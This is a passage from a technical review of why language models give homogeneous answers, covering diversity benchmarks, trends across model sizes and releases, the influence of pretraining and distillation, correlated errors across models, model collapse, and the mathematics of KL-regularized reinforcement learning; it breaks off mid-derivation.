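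Individual people are hard to use as a baseline because they remember what they said before, whereas a model in a new conversation usually doesn't. Researchers can still compare the style of different texts by the same person. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that a single speaker generally varied more within one kind of text than a single model did, and that speakers also differed more from one another than models did. Its measures, which include sentence length and richness of vocabulary, can't show whether one person also has a wider range of ideas than one model.

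Models can look narrow when their answers are compared with all valid answers, even where people might do no better. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models to write about a famous physicist. In 100 answers, the models named only about 6% of the physicists on a Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, they always gave Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200 others. Most people who can prove this would probably give Euclid's proof too. The result matters to a student who wants to see other methods, but it doesn't show that models are less varied than people.

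### Do larger models vary less?

Within a family of models, the larger ones often give less varied answers. Out of ten answers, Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters gave an average of 5.66 different ones, compared with 3.25 for the 9-billion version and 3.03 for the 27-billion version. The same data include exceptions, such as GPT-4o, which gave slightly more varied answers than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

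Some of the small models' variety is worthless, as the incoherent answers in Davey and colleagues' study show. NoveltyBench has a second score that accounts for quality. It imagines a user who looks at up to $k$ answers and, after each, goes on to the next with probability $p$:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{w_1 n_1 u_1 + \ldots + w_k n_k u_k}{w_1 + \ldots + w_k}, \qquad w_i = p^{\,i-1}$$

Here $w_i$ is the chance that the user reaches answer $i$, $u_i$ is the quality of that answer on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. With ten answers and the team's value of 0.8 for $p$, a model that repeats one perfect answer scores 2.24, while a model that gives ten different perfect answers scores 10.

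By this score, the smallest Gemma 2 model still did better than the largest, with 4.63 against 3.77. The smallest Llama model, from Meta, had the most varied answers of all 20 models (6.74 out of ten), but its utility was only 2.81, below the 3.76 of a Llama model eight times its size. The larger Gemma 2 models therefore lose useful variety, whereas the larger Llama models mostly lose bad answers.

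Wright and colleagues found the same tendency for factual claims. A medium-sized model's answers about a topic contained an effective number of about 910 claims. Small models averaged 219 more and large ones 186 fewer. The team didn't check whether the claims were true, and mistakes may account for part of the small models' lead, since a question usually has many more wrong answers than right ones. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) also found less variety in larger models when it compared the keywords in models' answers about climate change. The newest leading models regained some variety but were still no more varied than the small ones.

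In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 35 models the Divergent Association Task and found that larger models scored higher, with diminishing returns. These scores don't show that larger models give more varied answers, because the test measures how far apart in meaning the ten words within one answer are. A model could give the same ten unrelated words every time and get an excellent score. In an earlier study cited in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of models' responses to this test.

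None of this shows that size itself is the cause. Parikh notes that size, developer and post-training vary together in the census, and large models from the biggest companies probably get the most extensive post-training.

### Three years of releases

If bigger and better-trained models vary less, newer models should be more alike. Patel and colleagues tested this with 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model gave one answer to each of 100 Infinity-Chat prompts and one list of unusual uses for each of ten objects. They grouped the models into nine successive release periods and calculated the average cosine distance between models from different providers in the same period.

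For unusual uses, the distance fell by roughly a fifth, from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. For the Infinity-Chat prompts, it fell by only about 4%, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

To check these trends, the team repeated the calculation 1,000 times with a different choice of model to represent each family in each period. The distance fell every time, so the decline doesn't depend on which models were chosen. They didn't test whether it depends on the choice of prompts, and the earliest periods, which have the fewest models, influence the result most.

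Changes in format could also affect the distance, because each list of uses went into the embedding model as one text. This is probably a minor factor. In Wenger and Kenett's data, three wordings of the same task changed the length of the models' answers considerably, but the distance only ranged from 0.427 to 0.466. A drop of 0.1 is larger than that range, so it probably reflects some convergence in content.

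For factual claims, Wright and colleagues found the opposite trend. They tested 27 models from late 2022 to 2025 with 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, and used rarefaction to make the samples comparable. Newer models produced a wider range of claims in three of the four families, with Alibaba's Qwen the exception. The largest increases came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5.

Every model still had a narrower range than a web search. The first 40 Google results on a topic contained an effective number of 3,110 claims on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the best model, so search was at least 18.7% more varied. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) described GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than search, but the same figures put it about 16% lower. Hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic or asks a chatbot about it in 200 ways,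 so both counts describe what a whole population might see.

Giving models web pages to draw on added about 657 claims to an average of 940. Some countries' topics benefited more than others. For five of the eight countries with a suitable local-language Wikipedia, the models' claims reflected the English edition more than the local one.

The census shows no clear overall trend. Among 58 models from six major providers, later releases tended to give more conventional answers, with a correlation of -0.27 between release order and surprisal. But companies sell both large flagship models and smaller, faster ones, so a release may belong to a different tier from the one before it. When Parikh compared only models of the same tier, the correlation shrank to -0.12, which could easily be chance. With so few models, though, a modest trend could go undetected.

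The trend also differs by provider. GPT, Gemini, Qwen and xAI's Grok became more conventional. Anthropic's Claude models did too at first, falling from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5. Some later Claude models, such as Fable 5 (1.76) and Sonnet 5.5 (1.98), moved away from the consensus, while others, such as Fable 5.1 (1.30), stayed close to it. The decline within tiers is clearer without Claude (-0.40), but Parikh decided to exclude Claude after seeing the data and treats this analysis as exploratory.

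Default settings also affect these scores. Across 25 models that let users turn off reasoning, average surprisal was 1.54 with the default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off. Some of the apparent change between releases may therefore come from how companies serve their models.

### How the trends fit together

A more recent study measured similarity within and between models on the same prompts. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, took one model per year from each of five families, from 2024 to 2026, and collected 30 answers from each model to 279 Infinity-Chat prompts. They compared the answers on 25 measures, ranging from embeddings and shared phrases to the use of lists and typical opening lines. The table sets their results beside the other three:

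| Study | What it compares | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Creative and open-ended answers from different providers' models | More alike |
| Wright and colleagues | Factual claims within one model, over 200 wordings | More varied |
| Parikh | One-word answers of one model against all other models | No clear trend within tiers |
| Qiu and colleagues | Repeated answers from one model | More alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed |
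| Qiu and colleagues | Answers from different models | Further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed |

Variety within models and variety between them can move in opposite directions. In the earlier example, one assistant always writes about a river and the other always writes about a thief, so their answers never match and each has an effective number of one idea. If newer versions of both draw evenly on the same twenty metaphors, answers from different assistants match 5% of the time, but each assistant has an effective number of twenty ideas. A measure like Patel and colleagues' would show that the assistants had converged slightly, while one like Wright and colleagues' would show that each had become twenty times as varied. Qiu and colleagues' main result is the opposite change, in which each model's answers become less varied and different models' answers become less alike.

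The results of Patel and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues are harder to reconcile, because both studies compare different models' answers to Infinity-Chat prompts. Embeddings show convergence in both studies, but the two groups disagree about how much embeddings capture. Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers. The cosine similarity of whole answers had a correlation of 0.417 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning. When the same embedding model matched the answers sentence by sentence, the correlation was 0.606. For ratings of similarity in form, such as layout and length, the correlation with whole-answer similarity was only 0.140.

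That is a good reason not to rely on whole-answer embeddings alone, but a count of 14 out of 21 gives a change in punctuation the same weight as a change in content. Many of the 25 measures describe form, and two models that use headings or closing lines differently may still offer the same idea. The evidence that models are drifting apart is therefore stronger for how they write than for what they suggest.

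Wright and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues also seem to disagree about variety within a model, most likely because they used different kinds of prompts. Qiu and colleagues sent the same request 30 times, while Wright and colleagues pooled the answers to 200 different requests on a topic, from essays to specific questions. A newer model may answer any one request more consistently and still follow each request more closely. Longer, more detailed answers could also include more rare facts. Neither study tests these explanations directly. If the first is right, users of newer models will get less variety when they repeat a request, but more when they ask about different aspects of a topic.

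## How much of the sameness comes from web data?

The 105 models in Parikh's census come from more than twenty developers, yet 95% of the trees they named were oaks. The most obvious thing these models share is training text from the web, which could make them alike in several ways. Models may repeat whatever people write most often. Pretraining may leave them with preferences that only appear once they act as assistants. They may also learn from the same documents and, increasingly, from one another's outputs. The evidence suggests that training text strongly influences which answers models favour. It doesn't fully explain why one answer can make up 80% or 90% of responses, because base models trained on the same text can give much more varied answers.

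### Do models repeat the most common words?

Models don't seem to simply reproduce the word frequencies in their data. Parikh compared their answers in 96 categories with a list of word frequencies from several large collections of text. The models' most common answer was also the most frequent word in text, among all the answers that any model gave, in only 14 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common in writing as "carrot", but 92% of the vegetables that models named were carrots and only 4 of 828 were potatoes. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", the most common answer was "serendipity", which ranks 113th by frequency in text among the 122 words that models gave.

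Frequency also doesn't explain how dominant the favourites are. A model that drew from the candidates in proportion to their frequency would give the top answer 12% of the time on average, whereas the models tested gave it 63% of the time. Within a category, though, more frequent words did tend to come up more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.30.

Parikh argues that the test's imperfections all favour the frequency explanation, which would make that explanation's failure more convincing. I doubt this is true of one imperfection, which is that the list counts every use of a spelling. The count for "rose" includes the past tense of "rise", but the count for "orange" also includes the colour, which makes an unpopular fruit look like a strong candidate.

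A more important limitation is that how often people write a word differs from how often they offer it as an example. Potatoes may appear in more recipes than carrots, but a writer who needs an example of a vegetable may still pick a carrot. The students in the published norms also had favourites, and almost a third of them named an oak. When Parikh gave each model one vote per category, 92% of the votes went to answers that at least one student had also given. So the test rules out plain word counts as the explanation, but the models' favourites could still come from human writing.

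Base models already lean towards the same answers. Parikh took about six of the most popular answers in each category and checked which one a base model gave the highest probability. That answer was also the most popular one in the census in 56% to 68% of categories, depending on the base model, compared with 17% by chance.

### Preferences left over from pretraining

Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that pretraining creates the sameness and that fine-tuning only reveals or amplifies it. To test this, they had to teach a base model to answer requests without teaching it which answers to prefer. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general instructions and 30 requests for metaphors, all with answers. None of the general instructions involved writing a metaphor. The 30 metaphors all had the form "[topic] is a …" but avoided the five topics used in the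 test and any comparison that might influence the results.

The model then wrote 100 metaphors on each of the five topics. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map, although none of these comparisons had appeared in the 30 examples. Its answers about hope were more varied. On average, the most common metaphor made up 39% of the answers on a topic. The top-p cut-off contributed to this, since the average fell to 30% when the team removed it.

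Next, the team tested whether a single example could change the favourite. In separate training runs, they added one metaphor for each topic:

| Comparison in the added example | Share of answers that then used it |
|---|---|
| The model's favourite, such as a river for time | 48–92% |
| Its sixth most common, such as a thief for time | 1–12% |
| A food it had never used, such as a sandwich for time | 0% |

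The model was trained on each example 14 times and still never compared time to a sandwich. This is good evidence that a base model's existing preferences affect what it picks up from rare examples. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the training set contained five to seven copies, so the result doesn't rule out fine-tuning creating a favourite. Fortier and colleagues consider even one copy a generous test, since models converge on many answers that never occur in their post-training data. But they fine-tuned only one base model, on about a thousand examples, and developers' datasets can be thousands of times larger.

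They also tested three base models without any fine-tuning. When the models had to continue the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the answers were fairly varied, and Llama's ranged from a rubber band to a worm. Clear favourites appeared when the same sentence followed the words "Sure! Happy to help.", as if an assistant were replying:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
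|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

The agreement on doubt and language fits the idea that similar pretraining leads to similar favourite metaphors. But for time, two of the three base models favoured the thief, while the published sample answers from later versions of Olmo 3 7B all use a river. Llama's favourite for language changed from a bridge to a map with fine-tuning. A base model seems to lean towards several metaphors for the same concept, and later training helps determine which one it favours most.

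A base model learns clichés in pretraining, but how often it uses them also depends on the text before the request. After three clichéd metaphors, involving a rollercoaster, a drug and a storm, 99% of a base model's answers compared time to a river or a thief. After three less common ones, involving a library, a garden and a kettle, only 29% of the same model's answers did, and the rest included 26 different comparisons.

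It is also unclear whether these preferences come from human writing. Recent base models were probably trained on many transcripts of earlier assistants, and Olmo 3's pretraining ended with a phase that included sample instructions. A base model that continues "Sure! Happy to help." may be imitating older chatbots. Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge, was trained on more text of this kind. In line with Parikh's result, they found in a preliminary analysis that frequency in the pretraining text alone couldn't predict the favourites, but they haven't established what does.

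### Does one base model predict another's choices?

Metaphor prompts have countless possible answers, which makes it hard to compare whole output distributions. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) used 15 tasks that each have a fixed list of valid answers, such as picking a random digit or rolling a die. They studied two model families with public versions from each stage of training, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, which builds on Llama 3.1 8B. Every answer began with one of 100 set phrases, from "drum roll" announcements to "According to my calculations, the number is". For each task and model, they collected 2,000 valid answers per phrase, which gave them 100 distributions.

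The base models' distributions depended heavily on the phrase. One phrase led mostly to the digit 7, for example, and another to 1. After SFT, the phrase hardly mattered, and all 100 distributions resembled one that the base model had already produced. Samanta and colleagues call this one the seed, by analogy with the seed around which a crystal grows. To find it, they measure the distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ over $n$ options as the mean squared error:

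$$\text{MSE}(p, q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - q_i)^2$$

The seed is the base distribution with the smallest average distance to the distributions after SFT.

For each task, they then searched one model family's base-model distributions for the one closest to the other family's average distribution after SFT. The second family's answers converged on this "foreign seed" as well, and later training concentrated them further on the seed's most likely options. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the seed depends on the task and the data, not on the model.

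This is weaker than a prediction because the team picked the foreign seed, out of up to 100 candidates, for its fit to the other family's later answers. Some candidate would probably come fairly close even if the two families had little in common, especially for a six-sided die. A prediction would require fixing the seed before seeing those answers, which the team leaves for future work. The two families also aren't independent. The Allen Institute for AI developed both and based OLMo 2's post-training on the Tulu 3 recipe, so similar fine-tuning examples could have led them to the same numbers.

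For more open tasks, such as naming a random colour or giving a one-word metaphor for time, the 100 phrases weren't enough to find a seed. The experiments do show that these base models have many different ways of choosing a number and that SFT leaves them with one.

### Shared data and shared ancestry

Models may also resemble each other because they descend from the same earlier models. In the census, models from the same family shared particular rare answers more often than their general tendencies would predict. For 56 of the 93 models, the most similar model was from the same family, compared with about 43 expected by chance.

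Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, which is called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its chat model V3-0324 on outputs from its reasoning model R1. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. A later model, V3.2, gave the same answer all eight times in only 7 categories, though it descends from the same base and its training history also includes AI-written reasoning. Learning from AI text therefore doesn't by itself make a model repetitive, and the rest of the training must matter a lot.

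Parikh tracked how often Olmo 3.1 32B answered "serendipity" at different stages of training. The base model never gave this answer in 199 attempts, but after SFT it was the most common one, at 14%. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. Some of these include an imaginary tool, written by a language model, that picks random words, and it returns "serendipity" most often. This could be how one model's common answers spread to another. The change after SFT is also some evidence against the view that fine-tuning only amplifies answers the base model already favours, though 199 attempts can't rule out that the base model gives the word a probability of about 1%. Nobody has yet trained the model without these examples to see whether the word disappears.

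Controlled experiments on shared data are rare. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) called for research on how far similar training data give models the same failures. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested this with programs that classify people, for example by credit risk or employment. They measured how often all the models fail the same person, relative to what would happen if the failures were independent:

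$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ models fail the same person})}{P(\text{model 1 fails}) \times \cdots \times P(\text{model } k \text{ fails})}$$

Suppose two models each fail 10% of people. If their failures were independent, both models would fail 1% of people. If both actually fail 4%, $H$ is 4.

The models either all learned from the same examples or each had its own examples from the same dataset. Sharing examples generally raised $H$ and barely changed the error rates, with some exceptions. The comparison probably understates the effect of a common source, because even the separate examples came from the same dataset, much as two developers may collect different pages from the web.

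Sharing a pretrained model had a less predictable effect. Bommasani and colleagues trained programs to detect earrings or necklaces in photos of celebrities. Programs that started from CLIP, a large pretrained model, failed on the same people less often than programs that learned only from the celebrity photos. The team suspects that CLIP's much broader data kept the programs from picking up quirks of the celebrity photos. If so, the overlap in failures depends on how narrow the shared data are, as well as on whether data are shared. None of these programs generates text or images, so the results bear only indirectly on why assistants produce similar text.

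### Shared mistakes

Another way to look for a common source is to compare models' wrong answers, since two accurate models will agree on most correct answers no matter how they learned them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

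Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on errors, because some wrong options are usually more tempting than others. People who don't know an answer also tend to pick the same wrong option, and the study has no human comparison. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On Helm, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points. In the study's regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models.

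Better models may have learned more of the same misconceptions, or the questions they still get wrong may be those with an especially misleading option or a faulty answer key. Kim and colleagues also found that two models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They know of no published connection between the two, so hidden links between supposedly independent models may explain some of the agreement.

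Newer studies find shared errors in other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Shared errors may not fully explain this gap, because weaker models could also lower the vote's accuracy.

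*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) looks at rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from one model and 0.59 between answers from different models. For $N$ answers with an average correlation $r$ between their errors, the number of independent answers that would be equally useful is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

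With 30 answers from different models and $r = 0.591$, this gives 1.65, so the 30 answers are worth less than two answers with independent errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Because the outcome is part of both errors, it can make the correlation high even when the forecasts never change. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have a correlation of 1. The paper suggests overlapping web data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible causes, but it can't separate their effects.

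*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models as judges of other models' answers, suggests that training on web data isn't enough to produce shared errors. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The average was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. Open-weight models also learn mostly from the web, so this correlation should be higher if web data were enough to produce shared errors. Adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed the correlation among the leading models. Their similar capabilities or post-training methods may matter more than their shared training text, but the study doesn't identify the cause.

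### Do models come to see the same similarities?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow, even if one learns from text and another from images. If this idea, called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is right, two models could become alike without sharing any training documents, because their data describe the same world.

The usual tests compare representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each item. One test checks whether two models place the same items close together. For $n$ items, let $A_i$ be the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in the first model, and $B_i$ those in the second. The score is the share of these neighbours that the two models have in common:

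$$S = \frac{|A_1 \cap B_1| + \ldots + |A_n \cap B_n|}{nk}$$

The overlap is higher if, for example, both models have "river" and "stream" among the neighbours of "brook". With $k$ neighbours among $n$ items, two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more similar for purely statistical reasons. Several popular similarity scores rise with the length of the lists of numbers that models use to represent each item, even when the models are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours models with more layers. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the items in one model many times, recalculated the best match each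 time and counted only the similarity beyond what shuffling produced. After this correction, the trend for larger models to be more alike largely disappeared on scores that compare the overall arrangement of the items. Larger models still agreed more on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison mixes up two things. The scores that survived measure which items are related, while the ones that failed depend on distances. The paper therefore adds a test that compares overall arrangement without comparing distances. The test links all the items into one network of the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. By this measure, larger models also converge in their overall arrangement. The more strictly distances had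 to match, the weaker the convergence became.

The two papers agree that models increasingly share relationships between items, but disagree about how far those relationships extend. This sharing could help explain why models make similar mistakes. It is little evidence of repetition, because two models may represent exactly the same trees as similar to an oak and still name different trees when asked for one.

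### When AI text returns to the web

AI text may make the web more uniform than it is today. Some of that text comes from people who write with an assistant. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which readers rated stories written with AI help as more creative than unassisted ones, but the AI-assisted stories were more alike.

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies comparing people working with and without generative AI, and found that work done with AI was more alike. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at about a third of a standard deviation ($d = 0.334$), which is usually considered small. The effect was strongest when people had to find ideas for a specific problem, such as improving public transport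 (an example from Dolan (2026), *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*).

Comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common also show the effect, though other things changed over those years. Some evidence suggests that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using the tools. Both findings rest on few studies, and the review covers mostly text. A small effect could still matter for future training data if a large share of writers use the same few assistants.

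The greater worry is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in *Nature* in 2024. Chance alone can make each generation of models lose rare content. Suppose a model uses a certain metaphor in one text out of 1,000, and its successor is trained on 1,000 of its texts. There is a 37% chance that none of those texts contains the metaphor. If none does, the successor can't learn it from them, and neither can later models trained only on the successor's texts.

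The common reply is that AI text is adding to human writing on the web, not replacing it. If some of each new training set is human writing, a lost metaphor can come back. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this as part of a larger experiment. They trained small language models on their own outputs for ten rounds, starting from Wikipedia text. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in every round slowed the decline in prediction quality, as earlier studies had found.

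The researchers mainly wanted to know whether several models hold up better than one over repeated rounds of training on model outputs. They split the same amount of training text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models, then pooled the outputs and divided them up again to train the next round. A single model did best over the first few rounds because it learned from all the text at once. Over ten rounds, four models did best on average. Using several models made more difference than adding real text, and the advantage grew with larger models.

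These results may not carry over directly to commercial assistants. The models had only 124 to 355 million parameters, and in the main experiment they wrote by searching for highly probable text, which tends to be repetitive. A model that predicts Wikipedia well also may not write varied answers. Each model started with different training text, so it had learned things the others had not. If commercial assistants already give mostly the same answers, pooling their outputs would protect much less.

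## Why does mode-seeking training reduce variety?

Fortier and colleagues' base models already leaned towards a river or a thief. Training that maximises a score could turn that leaning into giving one answer 80% or 90% of the time, because it can push a distribution towards its peaks even when the data are varied. How far it does so depends on the exact objective, and the usual textbook explanation is only partly right.

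### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears in the Inception Score, measures how far one distribution is from another. The result depends on which distribution comes first. For a target $p$ and a model $q$, forward KL averages over the target's outputs and reverse KL averages over the model's:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}, \qquad \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

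Suppose the target compares time to a river in 49% of cases and to a thief in 49%, and the other 2% are nonsense. Two models fail to match it in different ways:

| | River | Nonsense | Thief | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| One-peak model | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Even model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Lower is better, so the even model does better under forward KL, even though a third of its answers are nonsense. The one-peak model does badly because it almost never produces a thief, and that term alone, $0.49 \ln(0.49/0.02)$, adds 1.57 to its forward score. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so the thief term has a weight of only 0.02. The even model's nonsense now adds more to its score, and the one-peak model does better. This is why textbooks call forward KL mode-covering and reverse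 KL mode-seeking.

Reverse and forward KL differ most for a model that can represent only one mode. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that if the modes don't overlap, a model that reproduces one of them perfectly has a reverse KL of $-\ln w$, where $w$ is that mode's share of the target. Reverse KL is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the largest mode, and the objective contains no separate penalty for missing the others. Forward KL would be infinite for any such model.

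Pretraining minimises forward KL, because forward KL is the sum of a term that depends only on the data and the average of $-\ln q(y)$ over the data, which is the next-token prediction loss. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out in a review of the mathematics that SFT also minimises forward KL. SFT can still narrow a model because it trains the model to cover the distribution of the example answers rather than that of the web.

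GANs are not clearly mode-seeking or mode-covering. With an ideal second network, the original GAN minimises the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their half-and-half mixture. In the example above, the JS divergence is 0.10 for the even model and 0.17 for the single peak, so minimising it favours the even model. The ideal objective therefore doesn't explain why GANs drop modes. The training procedure is a more likely reason. The generator only has to produce images that the current version of the second network accepts as real, and one convincing image may be enough for that.

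### What reinforcement learning aims at

RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it was before this stage:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best possible $\pi$, define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential function of the reward and then rescales:

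$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta\,[\ln \pi^*(y) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \ln Z]$. After substituting this into $J$, the terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and what remains is

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions, the optimum is $\pi^*$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this short proof, which also shows that maximising reward with this penalty is the same as minimising reverse KL towards the target $\pi^*$.

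The exponential makes that target very sensitive to small differences in reward. Suppose the reference model compares time to a river in 60% of its outputs and to a thief in the other 40%, and the river's reward is higher by 0.2. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a river rise from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{2} \approx 11$, so its share rises to about 92%. At $\beta = 0.05$, its share is about 99%.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) finds that, with common settings, even a perfectly trained model would often concentrate its outputs around a single peak. At $\beta = 0.001$, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that started out equally likely. Better optimisation or more computing power would then only bring the model closer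 to this repetitive target.

They also dispute the textbook account of how the direction of the divergence affects variety. Mode-seeking and mode-covering describe what happens when a model can't match its target distribution. A sufficiently flexible model can match it, and minimizing either divergence then gives the same result. In that case, variety depends on the shape of the target, which is determined by $\beta$, the rewards and the reference probabilities.

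Some developers have replaced the reverse-KL penalty with a forward one, hoping to cover more modes. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that this doesn't turn the training into forward-KL minimisation. It changes the target to

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the river and the thief, the two formulas give the river these shares:

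| $\beta$ | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 85.2% |
| 0.05 | 98.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.001 | practically 100% | 99.8% |

Both columns end in near-total dominance, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues' view that direction is not the main factor. Direction still matters, though. In the last row, the thief's chance is 1 in 500 under the forward penalty and about 1 in $10^{87}$ under the reverse penalty. This difference may be why *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion. In its experiments, a model trained with a reverse-KL term settled on one style of solution, while one trained with a forward-KL term kept several.

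The formula for the reverse penalty predicts behaviour in small simulations. In one, GX-Chen and colleagues calculated that the model's most likely output should switch from the more familiar of two good answers to the one with the higher reward at a $\beta$ of about 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. But real training usually stops long before the optimum. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small chat model on ordinary requests with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the average number of different answers fell only from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the margin of error.

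### Equal rewards for every correct answer

In RLVR, a correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The exponential factors for two correct answers are therefore equal and cancel, so the optimum keeps those answers in the same proportions as the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model gives one correct method 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of the objective, since it never raises the rarer method's share of correct answers. But the optimum doesn't lower that share either, so it can't explain why a model's correct answers would become less varied than those of the model it started from.

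Yet when GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model equally for answering "1" or "2", all but one of the runs with the standard objective ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The others settled on 2, so they had not reached the optimum, which would have kept 1 more likely.

Mode-seeking training reduces variety partly because the reward doesn't depend on how a model divides its probability among correct answers, and so doesn't correct accidental drift in that division (*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, 2026). *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that maximising the average reward pushes the model towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only resists this push.

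A very simple model shows where such a push can come from. Give each answer one adjustable score, turn the scores into probabilities in the usual way, and follow the exact gradient of the average reward $\bar{R}$ without any penalty. The score of answer $i$ then rises at the rate

$$\pi_i\,(R_i - \bar{R})$$

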